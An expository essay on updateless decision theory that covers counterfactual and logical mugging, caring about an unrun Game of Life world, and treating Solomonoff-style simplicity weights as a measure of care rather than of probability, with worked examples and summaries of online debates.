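If Omega uses a coin, it doesn't need to alter the agent's program, because it can run the program on the input "tails". A reader objected that there is no objective answer to what someone would do if the 10,001st digit were even, because the answer depends on how Omega is written, and an agent that knew how Omega was written could rewrite itself to get the reward. The reader accepted that the question has an answer if Omega asks only what the agent would do on being told that the digit is even. Nesov replied that the altered program is valid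 code and contains no contradiction. He conceded that it would be much harder to alter an agent's knowledge that 1 is odd, since so much of its other knowledge depends on this. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes the general problem of determining which laws of logic fail when we suppose that a false mathematical statement is true, and how this affects other statements.

In the discussion of cousin_it's post, someone proposed that Omega compare the lengths of proofs and believe the shorter one. Suppose the digit is odd. From the false premise that it is even, one can prove both that the agent pays and that it doesn't. If the agent is explicitly programmed to pay when asked, the proof that it pays is short, while the proof that it refuses requires a long calculation of the digit. Omega should therefore conclude that the agent pays. The rule is less helpful for a fact like 1 = 1, where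 the contradiction is only a step away. But an agent would never have agreed in advance to a deal that depended on such a fact, because it would already have known the answer.

Dai suggested a way to justify paying without taking impossible worlds seriously. When the agent's calculation returns "even", the digit may really be even, or the agent may be a copy that Omega has altered to return that answer. The agent can't tell which, so it doesn't know the digit and should pay for the sake of a world that, as far as it knows, may be the real one. This justification works only if Omega makes its prediction by running such copies.

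### A calculator that could have shown the other answer

Nesov also devised a case in which you learn about a mathematical fact from a calculator. A test asks whether Q is even, where Q is a formula too complicated for you to evaluate, and you have no reason to favour either answer. You type Q into a calculator that gives the right parity 99% of the time and makes its errors at random. It shows "even", so you write "even" on your test sheet. Omega then asks you to consider the world where the calculator instead showed "odd" for the same formula. In that world, Omega will write on your test sheet whatever you now tell it to.

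If you are updateful, you are now 99% sure that Q is even. Q's parity is the same in every world, so if the calculator showed "odd" in the other world, it probably made an error there. You therefore tell Omega to write "even".

If you are updateless, you go back to the prior.

| Parity of Q | Display | Prior weight |
|---|---|---|
| even | "even" | 0.495 |
| even | "odd" | 0.005 |
| odd | "even" | 0.005 |
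| odd | "odd" | 0.495 |

Your instruction takes effect only where the display reads "odd". There, Q is odd with prior weight 0.495 and even with prior weight 0.005, so you tell Omega to write "odd". Writing "even" on your own sheet and "odd" on the other gives the right answer with probability 0.99, compared with 0.5 for writing "even" on both.

You use the "even" you saw to decide what to write in the world where you saw it, but it doesn't change the weights you use to judge what happens where the display read "odd", since you made no such observation there. Nesov extends this to a case where you worked out the parity by a method that fails once in a trillion times, while in the other world you had only a calculator that is wrong one time in ten, and it gave the opposite answer. An updateless agent would still trust the calculator in that world, by 0.45 to 0.05. He thinks even a proof you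 had found yourself would make no difference.

A different prior can reverse the instruction. If the prior gives weight r to Q being even, then the worlds where the display reads "odd" have weight 0.01r with Q even and 0.99(1 − r) with Q odd. Writing "even" in those worlds is better only if r is above 0.99. If the prior already includes the parity of Q, the agent writes the true answer on both sheets, whatever either calculator shows.

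Several readers thought the answer also depended on how the two worlds are related. If Omega changes only the display, after the calculator has finished, then the "odd" in the other world is no evidence about Q, and what you saw in your own world is the better guide. It also matters how Omega chooses whom to visit. Suppose it visits one possible world at random and applies the instruction it gets there to every world with the opposite display. If you tell it to copy your own display, all the sheets are right 99% of the time and all are wrong the other 1%. If you tell it to leave the other sheets as their own displays suggest, 99% of the sheets are always right. Both instructions average 99%, so in this case your observation counts for as much in the other worlds as their own observations do.

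### The same coin or digit every week

In 2024 Demski described a version of the mugging that never ends. You pay Omega $100 because a coin landed tails. A week later Omega returns and asks for another $100 because of the same toss, and on its third visit it says it will come every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would also have come every week, and given you $10,000 for each week it predicted you would have paid on tails.

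Demski assumes that you can afford the payments, that each dollar is worth as much to you as the last, and that you discount later money so that the totals are finite. If each week counts for 99% as much as the one before, paying forever costs the equivalent of $10,000 on tails and brings the equivalent of $1,000,000 on heads. By the prior it is worth

0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 10,000 = $495,000.

Each week's payment adds a positive amount to this total, so any policy that stops paying is worse. An agent that planned to stop after 100 payments would give up about $181,000 of the value it assigned to the policy at the start. Omega can also use the same digit of π every week. If the prior gives an odd digit a weight of one half, the total is the same and the agent pays forever, even if it gets so much better at mathematics that the digit becomes as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

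Demski expects many readers who were happy to pay at first to have doubts by the hundredth week. By then they have paid $10,000 for the benefit of a world that never existed, and the possibility of the coin landing heads no longer feels real. He expects the digit of π to make them even more uneasy. But they knew on the first visit that the coin had landed tails and have learned nothing more about it since, so new information about the coin can't explain their doubts.

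Dai replied that updateless behaviour seemed fine in the repeated case. Another commenter compared the repeated case to a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, and saw no new difficulty. A third would pay every time if the mugging depended on a coin, but leaned towards never paying if it depended on a digit of π, because a different digit would conflict with the rest of what we know. Demski conceded that the example probably persuades only people who already share his intuition. He still thinks that an agent should eventually act on what it has learned. Vanessa Kosoy would keep the agent updateless about physics but let it learn about logic.

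Someone who wants to pay for a while and then stop could deny that the weekly gains simply add up. Demski sketches one way to do this, which treats the heads world and the tails world as two parties to a bargain. Suppose you start with $500 and Omega will come five times. If each party would have nothing without a deal, John Nash's standard rule for fair bargains tells you to maximize the product of what the two end up with.

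| Times you pay | Money on tails | Money on heads | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 0.25 million |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | $5,450 | 4.20 million |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | $10,400 | 6.15 million |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | $15,350 | 6.10 million |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | $20,300 | 4.05 million |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | $25,250 | 0 |

The average is highest when the agent pays all five times, while the product is highest when it pays twice. Demski admits that this is only a rough idea. In the mugging, the agent in the tails world gains nothing from the deal and has no reason to bargain, so he has to imagine the payments as part of some larger agreement.

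An agent that stops paying also faces the old objection that it is inconsistent, because at the start it would have preferred to become an agent that never stops. Demski replied in 2024 that he knew of no proof that updateless agents would want to keep their own decision rule either. In 2025, Demski and colleagues sketched proofs that some updateless agents would, under certain assumptions.

### What the agent can do with the digit

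An agent that pays every week may still know the digit. Suppose a bookmaker offers it $100 for naming the digit's parity correctly and charges it $100 for a mistake. If the agent can only choose between the answers "even" and "odd", both have an expected value of zero under its prior. It does better if it can choose a program to run, an idea that cousin_it's workshop post takes from Dai. The program "compute the digit and name its parity" wins $100 whether the digit is even or odd, because in a world where the digit is odd the computation returns an odd number. So the agent computes the digit, says "even" and wins $100. Under the same prior, its best program for dealing with Omega is one that pays.

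The workshop post also outlines how to calculate such values when one of the worlds is impossible. The agent gives weights to several mathematical theories, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic plus the claim that the billionth digit of π is even, and the same axioms plus the claim that it is odd. One of these theories is inconsistent, so anything can be proved from it. But the agent samples proofs at random, favouring short ones, and a proof that exploits the contradiction will usually be long. To estimate the probability that running a certain program leads to a given level of utility, the agent takes the sampled proofs that begin with it running that program and end with some level of utility, and calculates the share that end at the given level.

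A computed fact can even affect whether the agent pays Omega. Suppose the stakes are smaller, so that the agent pays $1 if the digit is even and gets $2 if it is odd. It can first compute a clue that points to the right parity three times in four. Paying regardless of the clue is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50. Paying only when the clue points to "odd" is worth

0.5 × (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1) = $0.625,

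so the best policy uses the clue. This works only if Omega leaves the clue unchanged when it imagines the digit coming out the other way. The digit itself can't serve as a clue, because it is the very thing Omega imagines to be different. However many times the agent computes an 8, it will keep paying the original $100 unless its prior gave an odd digit a weight below 1/101.

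## Caring about a mathematical world that no computer runs

Unlike a world in which an even digit of π is odd, the history of a cellular automaton contains no contradiction, even if nobody computes it. In *Preferences without Existence*, a short dialogue from 2014, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant imagines someone who cares how such a history turns out.

The automaton is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of square cells, each either live or dead. At every step, a live cell stays live if two or three of the eight cells around it are live, a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

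One speaker, A, tells the other, B, that a square of 2791 by 2791 live cells will eventually give rise to evolving creatures. (Garrabrant notes that this is not true.) The creatures have developed language and a civilization. Around step 1,578,891,000,000,000, one of them has worked out the theory of a doomsday device that would kill everyone and leave the grid empty, and many others are trying to stop him. A knows this because his colleagues have simulated the grid up to that step. B hopes the creatures survive.

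A then announces that the project has become top secret. The simulation will continue, but nobody will ever learn the result. B still hopes the creatures survive, because his utility function includes preferences between universes even if he never finds out what happens in them. Next, A says that the project is over and the simulation has stopped, so the creatures won't survive. B answers that he was talking about the mathematical laws that determine the creatures' world, not the simulation. He hopes that those laws, if run for long enough, do interesting things, and he says this would be beautiful even if nobody ever ran them.

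If the result is kept secret, B loses only the knowledge of it. People often care about things they will never learn, as when a dying parent wants her children to do well. If the run is cancelled, there is also no longer a physical process that corresponds to the creatures' later lives. B can still hope, because the starting square and the rule already determine whether there are creatures at any later step. Running the computer would only let somebody find out, just as a calculator displays a digit of π without determining it. Someone who stops hoping when the computer stops, because she thinks a life has to be physically run to matter, cared about the computer's activity.

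### Influence over a fixed result

In the dialogue, B only hopes that the creatures survive. To pursue their survival as a goal, he would need a choice that affects it, and it is hard to see how a choice could affect a mathematical fact.

*Controlling Constant Programs* addresses this difficulty for updateless agents. An ordinary control problem has something to set, such as the dial on a heater, and the outcome depends on the setting in a known way. A program with no parameters has nothing to set, so asking how to get a good result from it seems meaningless.

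But suppose the program contains the agent's algorithm, S. The program gives S a question and returns 9 if S answers "right" and 5 if S answers "left". Both are fixed pieces of code, so the program can have only one result. S examines the program, as Dai's design in *Towards a New Decision Theory* requires, and works out what the program would return for each answer. S prefers 9, so it answers "right". The result was always 9, and S controls it only in the sense that it is 9 because of how S chooses.

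One participant in the early discussions objected to the word "control". He said that whether he has an odd or even number of eyes open is a function of him, but he would not say that he controls the abstract function. Another participant replied that this is the usual sense of control, stated more generally, and that turning a dial is a special case. The reply went further than Dai's design by claiming that an agent could control mathematical structures that have no time in them and do not contain the agent in any form, as long as those structures depend logically on what the agent decides.

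A more serious objection is that, to compare its answers, S must suppose that it answers "left", which is mathematically false. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz criticises functional decision theory on this point in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He argues that the theory requires us to suppose that a function had a different output, but gives no way to compute the probability of anything on that supposition. He also sees no obvious need for such a supposition. An agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem", which is contingent, since some possible agents do choose A.

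This replacement doesn't easily extend to abstract worlds. Schwarz supposes that B had been a different kind of agent, but the Game of Life would then have had exactly the same history, including any process in it that gives B's actual answer. The supposition bears on the automaton only as evidence. If B knows that some process there runs the same algorithm as he does, but hasn't yet worked out what the algorithm will output, learning his own answer would tell him the answer given there. So an agent that wants to act for the creatures must either evaluate impossible suppositions or treat its choice as evidence about a mathematical fact.

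### When the goal changes a choice

Suppose first that nothing in the automaton depends on the agent's decision rule. The creatures' fate is then the same under every policy, so it adds the same amount to each policy's value. If the woman with the barometer gave 3 points to their survival, and they do survive, all four of her policies would be worth 3 points more, and she would still choose the same one. She might pay to have the simulation finished so that she could learn the result, but this would not help the creatures. As far as the dialogue shows, B is in this position, since A never mentions anything on the grid that depends on how B makes decisions.

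The agent's policy can make a difference to the creatures, however, if the automaton contains a process that computes it. This is possible in principle, because a suitable pattern in the Game of Life can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. Suppose the creatures build a machine that runs the agent's algorithm, give it a description of their grid and the doomsday device, and carry out whatever plan it returns. Their survival then depends on the action that the agent's policy assigns to that description. The physical agent will never receive the description, so its policy can assign the action that is best for the creatures without changing the agent's behaviour in the physical world or sacrificing anything there.

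The process has to compute the same policy, or at least something whose answers depend on it, and this may be hard to satisfy. One critic of updateless decision theory points out that even in simple cases, different instances of an agent have different amounts of computing power, so their reasoning can diverge. He would rather give all the instances the same values and let them cooperate as unrelated agents might. Those values would have to make sense in worlds without our physical laws, to agents who may not know which laws govern their own world. He says he is "utterly confused" about how to define such values.

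A real conflict arises when the agent makes the same observation in both worlds. It might receive a bare mathematical question, for example, with no sign of who is asking. Its policy has only one entry for that question, so it must give the same answer in the physical world and in the automaton. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that action a is worth 10 in the physical world and 0 in the automaton, while action b is worth 0 in the physical world and 7 in the automaton. Let w be the weight on the physical world and v the weight on the automaton. Then

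EU(a) = 10w and EU(b) = 7v,

so b is better when 7v is greater than 10w. If the two weights add up to one, this happens when v is above 10/17, or about 0.59. With v at 0.6 and w at 0.4, b is worth 4.2 and a is worth 4.0. The agent in the physical world does b and gets nothing there.

The agent would make the same choice if it updated, because its observation fits both worlds and so doesn't change the ratio of their weights. It makes the sacrifice because it gives weight to the automaton and can't tell which world it is in.

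If the agent can also observe something that differs between the two worlds, such as its surroundings, its policy must specify an action for each of the two observations.

| In the physical world | In the automaton | Value with w = 0.4 and v = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| a | a | 4.0 |
| a | b | 8.2 |
| b | a | 0 |
| b | b | 4.2 |

Doing a in the physical world and b in the automaton is best here for any positive weights, because each action now affects only one term of the sum. Following an imperfect observation can also be best. Suppose each world contains many occasions for the choice, and a sign identifies the world correctly on four fifths of them. When the sign indicates the physical world, a is worth 0.4 × 0.8 × 10 = 3.2, and b is worth 0.6 × 0.2 × 7 = 0.84. When it indicates the automaton, a is worth 0.8 and b is worth 3.36. The agent therefore still follows the sign, for a total of 6.56.

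The conflict can return even if the agent knows exactly where it is. Suppose the machine in the automaton calculates what the agent does on seeing the physical world, and the creatures get their 7 points only if the answer is b. The agent must again choose one action by weighing 10w against 7v. This resembles counterfactual mugging, with the automaton in place of heads, except that seeing tails rules out heads, while an agent that sees the physical world learns only that it is not in the automaton. If v were the probability that the automaton is our universe, updating would reduce it to zero and the agent would choose a. If v is a caring measure, the agent can update on everything it sees about its location and still choose b for the creatures' sake.

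Garrabrant doubted that anyone could use this in practice. In the comments on his dialogue, the writer Brian Tomasik suggested that someone who, like B, cares more about simple worlds might sacrifice his own world for a simpler one that contains an agent like him. Garrabrant replied that merely knowing you are in the more complex world would probably make your decisions too different from those of the agent in the simpler one. Tomasik thought it could still work for decisions that don't depend on this knowledge. His example was a person simulated at the level of neurons, then molecules, then quantum physics, whose choices would be nearly the same each time. Garrabrant found this plausible but was unsure, and he thought we understand far too little to start making such sacrifices.

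### A goal about all of mathematics

An agent might care about every mathematical structure, as Dai suggested it should by default. One might expect it to neglect its own surroundings, since the physical world would be one item on an endless list. It need not. Write c(m) for the agent's caring measure on a structure m, and suppose that the weighted utilities add up to something finite. Then

EU(π) = K + Σ c(m) · u_m(π),

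where the sum covers only structures that depend on the agent's policy and K is the contribution of all the others. K is the same for every policy, so it drops out of every comparison, however much of mathematics it includes.

When the woman reads her barometer, only the structures affected by what she does on that reading remain relevant. If a mathematical structure describes our physical world, it is one of them, because it contains a woman looking at a barometer. Getting soaked there lowers her score, so she takes the umbrella when the reading is low. Garrabrant's B explains his own behaviour in much the same way. He isn't sure whether he cares more about our world or the creatures' world, but he finds ours far easier to change, so he acts mostly for the sake of its future.

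All this depends on the physical world being among the structures she cares about. If it were not, and none of the structures she cared about depended on what she did about the weather, she would have no reason to stay dry. Her reason to stay dry also depends on the weights of structures that match everything she has seen and then behave strangely, for instance those where rain starts to fall only on people with umbrellas. B gives such structures little weight because they are complicated.

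### Is there an actual world to ignore?

It still seems odd to describe an agent as caring about a world that it knows isn't actual. Tyrrell McAllister tried to avoid this description in *UDT Agents as Deontologists* (2010), which predates the dialogue and is about counterfactual mugging. He thought it was clear why somebody would build an updateless agent if they expect to collect its winnings and don't yet know how the coin will land. He was puzzled by what the agent itself could be thinking when it hands over $100 for nothing, and he set out three possible answers.

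| How we might picture the agent | What it takes to be actual | Why it is content after paying |
|---|---|---|
| It acts in all possible worlds at once | every world equally | it did as well as it could across all of them |
| It also cares about worlds that are merely possible | one world | in a merely possible world it received $10,000 |
| It is a deontologist | one world | it did the right thing |

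McAllister thought Dai held roughly the view in the top row, and he argued for the one in the bottom row. A deontologist judges an act by whether it is right according to some rule, whatever its results. For McAllister's agent, the right act is the one that maximises a function its builder installed. Finding that act involves considering possible worlds, but the agent doesn't have to believe in them or care about them. It cares only whether its present act is right, which is one small feature of the actual world. If Omega asked it to give up utility instead of money, it could not comply, because doing the right thing would always have given it all the utility available.

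McAllister's proposal doesn't change how the agent chooses. He compares the proposal to Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we make sense of a creature's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. He thought the proposal's advantage was that it lets us describe the agent as learning which world is actual. If we say instead that the agent cares about every world it started with, it is hard to see what it has learned, since it still takes account of programs that it knows nobody will run.

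Vladimir Nesov, the post's main critic, objected that calling an algorithm's output "right" doesn't explain how the algorithm decides. A program that adds one to any number does the right thing, by its own standard, whenever it adds one. McAllister answered that we rarely need such a description, because we can explain most agents by what they expect to happen in the actual world. That explanation doesn't fit an updateless agent that pays Omega, so we need another.

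A more basic objection in the thread is that a decision procedure can care only about things accessible to it, and "the actual world" is not one of them. It can use a description of possible worlds and a way of interpreting its observations, but it has no use for a further fact about which world is real. McAllister replied, as a realist, that an agent is a physical implementation of an algorithm, that the universe is an implementation too, and that not every algorithm is run. He added that he was discussing what the agent might believe exists, not proposing to put "actual" into the decision procedure. Another reader raised a similar objection to the first two rows of the table. If the agent gives the actual world no special treatment, then "actual" is just a label on one world in its list, and it is unclear why the agent would try to work out which world has the label.

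The unrun automaton supports the objection as far as it concerns the procedure. If the agent had an internal test of whether it is actual, a process in the automaton that computes the same policy from the same observations would go through the same steps and get the same answer, although nobody runs it. The test therefore couldn't distinguish the agent from that process. Observations such as cells on a grid or rain on a window could distinguish them, and an agent can act on what it observes. Garrabrant explains everyday talk of existence similarly. When a reader asked what it means to say that Paris exists and Tolkien's city of Minas Tirith doesn't, he said that "exists" there means "exists within the visible universe", which is defined relative to the speaker.

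So an updateless agent can respond to everything it sees and still give the actual world no extra weight for being actual.

McAllister's account also fits the automaton less well than it fits Omega. The deontological agent needs no reason for maximising its function, because its builder had one. In the Omega case, the builder expected to profit. But a builder can't expect to gain anything by adding a term that rewards the survival of creatures on a grid that nobody will ever run. Either he made a mistake or he cares about the creatures himself, in which case the account has only moved the puzzling goal from the agent to its builder.

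### Could evolution produce such a preference?

Human preferences came from natural selection, and cousin_it, whose posts on logical priors appeared before the dialogue, doubted that selection could have given anyone B's preferences. He asked whether the first of our ancestors to care about all possible worlds were monkeys, fish or bacteria. There also could not be a law that every mind must weigh worlds as B does, because one can build an updateless agent with any caring measure.

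Garrabrant answered that even bacteria rely on chemistry not changing over time. cousin_it thought this showed only that bacteria are adapted to their environment. He saw evolution as a kind of learning that starts with a broad prior and narrows it as organisms succeed or fail. On this view, once evolution has incorporated some facts about the world, there is no reason for it to produce a mind that starts again from the original prior, because a mind that starts with those facts would be much more efficient.

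Garrabrant then asked whether the complaint would still apply if he said he cared only about universes that contain him. He saw no difference between this and caring about all universes, because his actions don't change the ones he isn't in. cousin_it pointed out that the automata in the dialogue don't contain Garrabrant, yet he had said he cared about them. Garrabrant replied that his decision procedure is independent of such preferences, so they bring no evolutionary disadvantage.

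Garrabrant's defence is strongest when the agent can do nothing to further its goal, and it works for the dialogue as written. If nothing on the grid depends on how B chooses, his hope for the creatures never makes him lose a meal or a mate, so selection cannot remove it. The defence would fail for an animal that had to choose between a and b without knowing which world it was in. If the animal chose b, it would lose 10 points in the only world where it has descendants, and selection would favour its rivals.

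The absence of a disadvantage also doesn't explain why anyone would have the preference. Another commenter, Kutta, offered a partial explanation. Simple models are easier to remember and reason with, so a taste for them is useful, and it may contribute to a mathematician's sense of elegance. Evolution never gave us a direct reason to care about aliens either, but we can care about them because intuitions that evolved for dealing with other people also respond to things that resemble people. B's creatures have a language, a civilization and a villain, so they could easily trigger the same intuitions. If his hope comes from these intuitions, it is a by-product of preferences that did help his ancestors. His statement that he has this hope is the only evidence of it, since it changes none of his choices.

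## Weighting every mathematical world by its simplicity

Garrabrant's dialogue is about one cellular automaton, but he wrote it to illustrate his belief that all mathematical structures make up a single infinite multiverse, no part of which exists more or is more likely than any other. Tegmark (2007) argues for part of this in *The Mathematical Universe*. He claims that if an external reality exists completely independent of humans, then, on a broad enough definition of mathematics, our physical world is an abstract mathematical structure. If so, it is hard to say what our world has that the unrun automaton's history lacks.

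Someone who accepts this still has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. It rains on her in infinitely many worlds and stays dry in infinitely many others, so she can't decide by counting them. She needs to weight them, but if all the worlds are equally real, the weights can't measure how likely each is to be the real one. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai listed four things the weights might measure.

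| Which worlds are real | What a world's weight measures | Dai's difficulty with it |
|---|---|---|
| only one | how likely it is to be the real one | we know nothing about what makes one world real, and most possible worlds are lifeless |
| all of them | how likely I am to be in it | before I observe anything, I have no reason to favour any world, yet the weights can't all be equal |
| all, to different degrees | how real it is | we know nothing about what sets the degrees |
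| all of them | how much I care about it | it seems arbitrary to care more about some worlds than others |

The weights can't all be equal because infinitely many equal positive weights add up to infinity, and infinitely many zeros add up to nothing.

In every row, Dai worries about arbitrariness. A prior is meant to express total ignorance, but any particular prior contains information. Evolution may have built useful information into our genes, but Dai argues that we can trust it only as far as evolution resembles Bayesian updating, and then evolution needs a prior of its own. He leans towards the last row because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. He admits that this may only add another hard problem to those we already call "values", since moral philosophy would have to choose the weights as well as the utility function.

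### Solomonoff's prior as a measure of care

B, the character in Garrabrant's dialogue who hopes that the creatures survive, cares about worlds in proportion to their simplicity. Solomonoff's prior makes this precise. It is defined using a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, which reads a tape of random bits. The probability that the tape begins with a particular program of n bits is 2⁻ⁿ. A world's weight is the total probability of all the programs that produce it, so it depends mostly on the shortest one. If describing a world takes ten more bits, its weight is about a thousand times smaller.

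David Matolcsi's *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026) gives the example of two laws that fit everything we have seen as of 31 May 2026 equally well. Under the first, the sun rises every day, and under the second, it rises every day until 1 June and never again. The second law needs extra instructions to specify the date. If they take 20 bits, it gets about a millionth of the first law's weight. No algorithm can compute the prior exactly, so anyone who uses it has to approximate.

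B uses the weights, which Solomonoff meant as degrees of belief, as degrees of care. Late in the dialogue, A tells him that the creatures live in a different automaton, whose rules take millions of bits to describe. B still hopes they survive, but much less strongly, because he finds it more beautiful when an interesting world arises from simple beginnings. He then claims that he makes exactly the same choices as someone who thinks simple worlds are more likely.

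A objects that B doesn't actually anticipate seeing simple things. B answers that he cares more about what he does in the cases where he sees them, so he prepares for those cases, and asks what else anticipation could be. Matolcsi similarly thinks that anticipating an event means spending time on its consequences, which is useful only if the event happens, and that being surprised means meeting a situation one made no plans for. A also asks B why their world looks simple, since this seems very unlikely. B asks by what measure it is unlikely, since he doesn't believe there is a measure of existence.

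### Only the product matters

B's claim rests on the fact that expected utility depends on weights and utilities only through their products. Suppose a woman gives rain a weight of 0.1 and dry weather a weight of 0.9, and assigns a utility of −50 to getting wet and −3 to carrying an umbrella. If both weights change to 0.5, and her utilities are multiplied by 0.2 in rain and 1.8 in dry weather, each choice keeps the same expected utility.

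| | Weight of rain | Weight of dry | Carrying the umbrella | Leaving it at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × (−3) + 0.9 × (−3) = −3 | 0.1 × (−50) + 0.9 × 0 = −5 |
| Rescaled | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × (−0.6) + 0.5 × (−5.4) = −3 | 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5 |

The totals are the same, and they would be the same for any other option she might consider. In general, if p is the original set of weights and q is any other set of positive weights, then

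Σ p(w) · u_w(π) = Σ q(w) · [p(w)/q(w)] · u_w(π),

so one can exchange p for q by multiplying the utilities in each world w by p(w)/q(w). Her choices reveal only the product of weight and utility. She may think that rain is unlikely, or she may give rain and dry weather equal weight and care less about what happens when it rains. Nobody could tell which by watching what she does.

One could separate the two factors if some prize were worth the same to her in every world. Matolcsi looks for such a prize because he would like to define a probability as the odds at which someone is indifferent between two bets. Money doesn't work, because someone might prefer a bet that pays one dollar if there is no hyperinflation to a bet that pays ten dollars if there is, simply because ten dollars would then buy very little.

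He then tries chocolate, and tests it on Sleeping Beauty, a well-known puzzle in which researchers toss a fair coin and wake a woman once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails. She forgets each waking. In his version, she chooses at each waking between getting a chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below p. Her probability of heads is the value of p at which she has no preference. If two forgotten chocolates are worth twice as much as one, she compares 0.5 with 0.5p + 0.5 × 2p, so p is 1/3. If repeating an identical experience adds nothing, she compares 0.5 with her chance of getting at least one chocolate, which is 0.5p + 0.5(2p − p²), so p is about 0.382. Her "probability" therefore depends on how much she values repeating an experience she has forgotten.

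The best prize Matolcsi finds is a happy planet that appears far away, where nothing on Earth affects it. This works for questions about rain and hyperinflation, but not for the number of alien civilizations, since one more happy planet may be worth less in a crowded universe. To pick a prize that is equally valuable in every world, one already has to judge what matters in each of them.

### Evidence still guides the agent

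An agent that treats its weights as care might seem free to ignore evidence. In ordinary cases it can't, because of the splitting result. When the woman with the barometer gets a low reading, rain counts three times as much as dry weather in her comparison, whether or not she rescales the weights. In general, for any two worlds w and v in which the agent sees o,

c(w)/c(v) = P(w | o)/P(v | o),

where c is the caring measure and P starts from the same numbers but treats them as probabilities.

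A world that the agent cares little about can therefore come to determine everything it does. Suppose all objects fall at the same rate in one world, while in another a certain tropical fruit floats upwards. If this exception takes ten extra bits to describe, the agent cares about the first world 1,024 times as much as about the second. Before it lets go of the fruit, it acts almost entirely for the first world. If the fruit then floats upwards, the agent acts for the second world, because nobody in the first has seen this happen.

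The two readings still differ in what they allow an agent to conclude about where it is. If all possible observers exist equally, then on Benya Fallenstein's account in *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (2014), people who see an orderly world are probably not in a truly simple one, a consequence Fallenstein finds unsettling. Suppose physicists discover a simple automaton that fits every experiment. Running it wouldn't necessarily produce those physicists, because somebody might have intervened in their world's history so that orchids never evolved. People there would do the same experiments and think that the automaton describes their world, when it describes a world with orchids. People who see an orderly world should still act as if they are in a simple one, because the simple world is the one they care about most, and its inhabitants do well if everyone who reasons this way acts on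 that assumption.

Under a proposal called pseudo-Bayesian decision theory, updating can be understood as a kind of indifference. Someone who updates doesn't care what happens in worlds where she does not exist as a conscious observer, though she still considers the worlds her evidence excludes possible. This matches ordinary updating only if "she" means someone who has seen exactly what she has seen. When a coin lands tails, for example, the heads world contains nobody who has seen tails, except perhaps inside Omega's prediction.

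This allows for agents that are partly updateless. Suppose that, after seeing tails, someone cares k times as much about the heads world as about her own, where k is between 0 and 1. In Nesov's version of the mugging, she pays $100 if k is above 0.01. If the prize on heads is only $101, she pays only if k is above 100/101, or about 0.99. A fully updateless agent pays in both cases. Before the toss, though, the partly updateless agent cares about heads and tails equally, so she would want to bind herself to pay even in the $101 case, where she might later refuse. She would avoid this conflict if her caring measure stayed fixed.

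### Caring less about people whose physics is complicated

Weighting worlds by simplicity seems unfair to people in complicated worlds. Kutta, the commenter who traced B's hope to instincts evolved for dealing with people, thought it made little sense to care less about people because their physics is uglier. Pain presumably hurts just as much in a world whose laws take a million bits to write down. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Fallenstein's post, told Garrabrant that before he knew of the problem of choosing a measure, he would probably have condemned this attitude as "physics racism".

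Dai replied to Kutta by counting copies. Suppose that one world's program is 10 bits long and another's is 13 bits long. Of all 20-bit tapes, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 begin with the first program and 2⁷ = 128 begin with the second. If each tape counts equally, the simpler world gets eight times the weight, as under Solomonoff's prior, because there are eight times as many copies of the people in it, even though each copy matters the same as anyone else.

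The reply works for tapes of 20 bits, but Dai's tapes are infinitely long. Infinitely many begin with the first program and infinitely many begin with the second, and one can pair them off with none left over. The simpler world has more copies only if one first gives half the weight to tapes beginning with 0, a quarter to those beginning with 00, and so on. This measure is natural, but Garrabrant accepted that it is a choice. He justified his own weights in the same way but wouldn't say that simple worlds have more copies, since he recognised no measure except the one he assigned. In his reply to Kokotajlo, he called his weights the closest he could get to treating all worlds equally.

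Fallenstein's own objection is about how fast the weights fall. Fallenstein mostly agrees that all worlds exist equally and that simple ones deserve more care, but isn't certain. If some worlds do exist more than others, it would be important to find out, so Fallenstein suggests continuing to investigate that possibility until something blatantly disorderly happens. For example, everyone on Earth might hear a bell, followed by a voice announcing that they live in a mathematical multiverse without a measure. After that, one would act on the assumption that there is no measure.

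This plan would be silly if one weighted worlds by simplicity. Suppose that adding the voice to an otherwise simple world takes 1,000 bits. The new world then gets about 10⁻³⁰¹ of the original's weight, so being right in that world gains almost nothing. Yet the plan seems good to Fallenstein, who still sees a simple world with one strange event as pretty simple. If that intuition is sound, Fallenstein's care for a world doesn't halve with each extra bit. B's doesn't seem to either. A million extra bits would reduce a world's weight by a factor with about 300,000 digits, and someone who cared that little about the creatures would be unlikely to say he still hopes they survive.

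Garrabrant said he had shared Fallenstein's reaction at first, but on reflection he thought he might care that much about simplicity, because in the model with infinite tapes it amounts to caring about every tape equally. He suspected that we are misled by a habit that makes sense within one world, where a second copy of a good thing is often worth less than the first. Fallenstein answered that counting the tapes differently didn't address the point.

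### Why simplicity and not something else?

If weights are a matter of taste, one might choose weights that favor pleasant worlds. In the discussion of Dai's post, a reader asked why anyone should adopt weights on which the world "is allowed to do lots of horrible things to me", such as killing him. He could instead choose a "wishful thinking" prior and care only about worlds where everything turns out as he wants. Dai replied that people don't care about worlds in this way. He asked whether the reader, given a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real, would put all his money into lottery tickets for the sake of the worlds where he wins. If the reader would carry on much as before, Dai said, he already cares more about simple worlds. The reader promised to think about this but still felt there was a question about what he would actually experience, noting that wishing for things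 hadn't worked for him in the past.

Dai's reply shows that most people's behaviour fits weights that favour simple worlds. This is weak evidence that people care more about simple worlds, because care and belief can lead to the same behaviour. Someone who believes that only one world exists, and that it is probably simple, also declines the lottery tickets.

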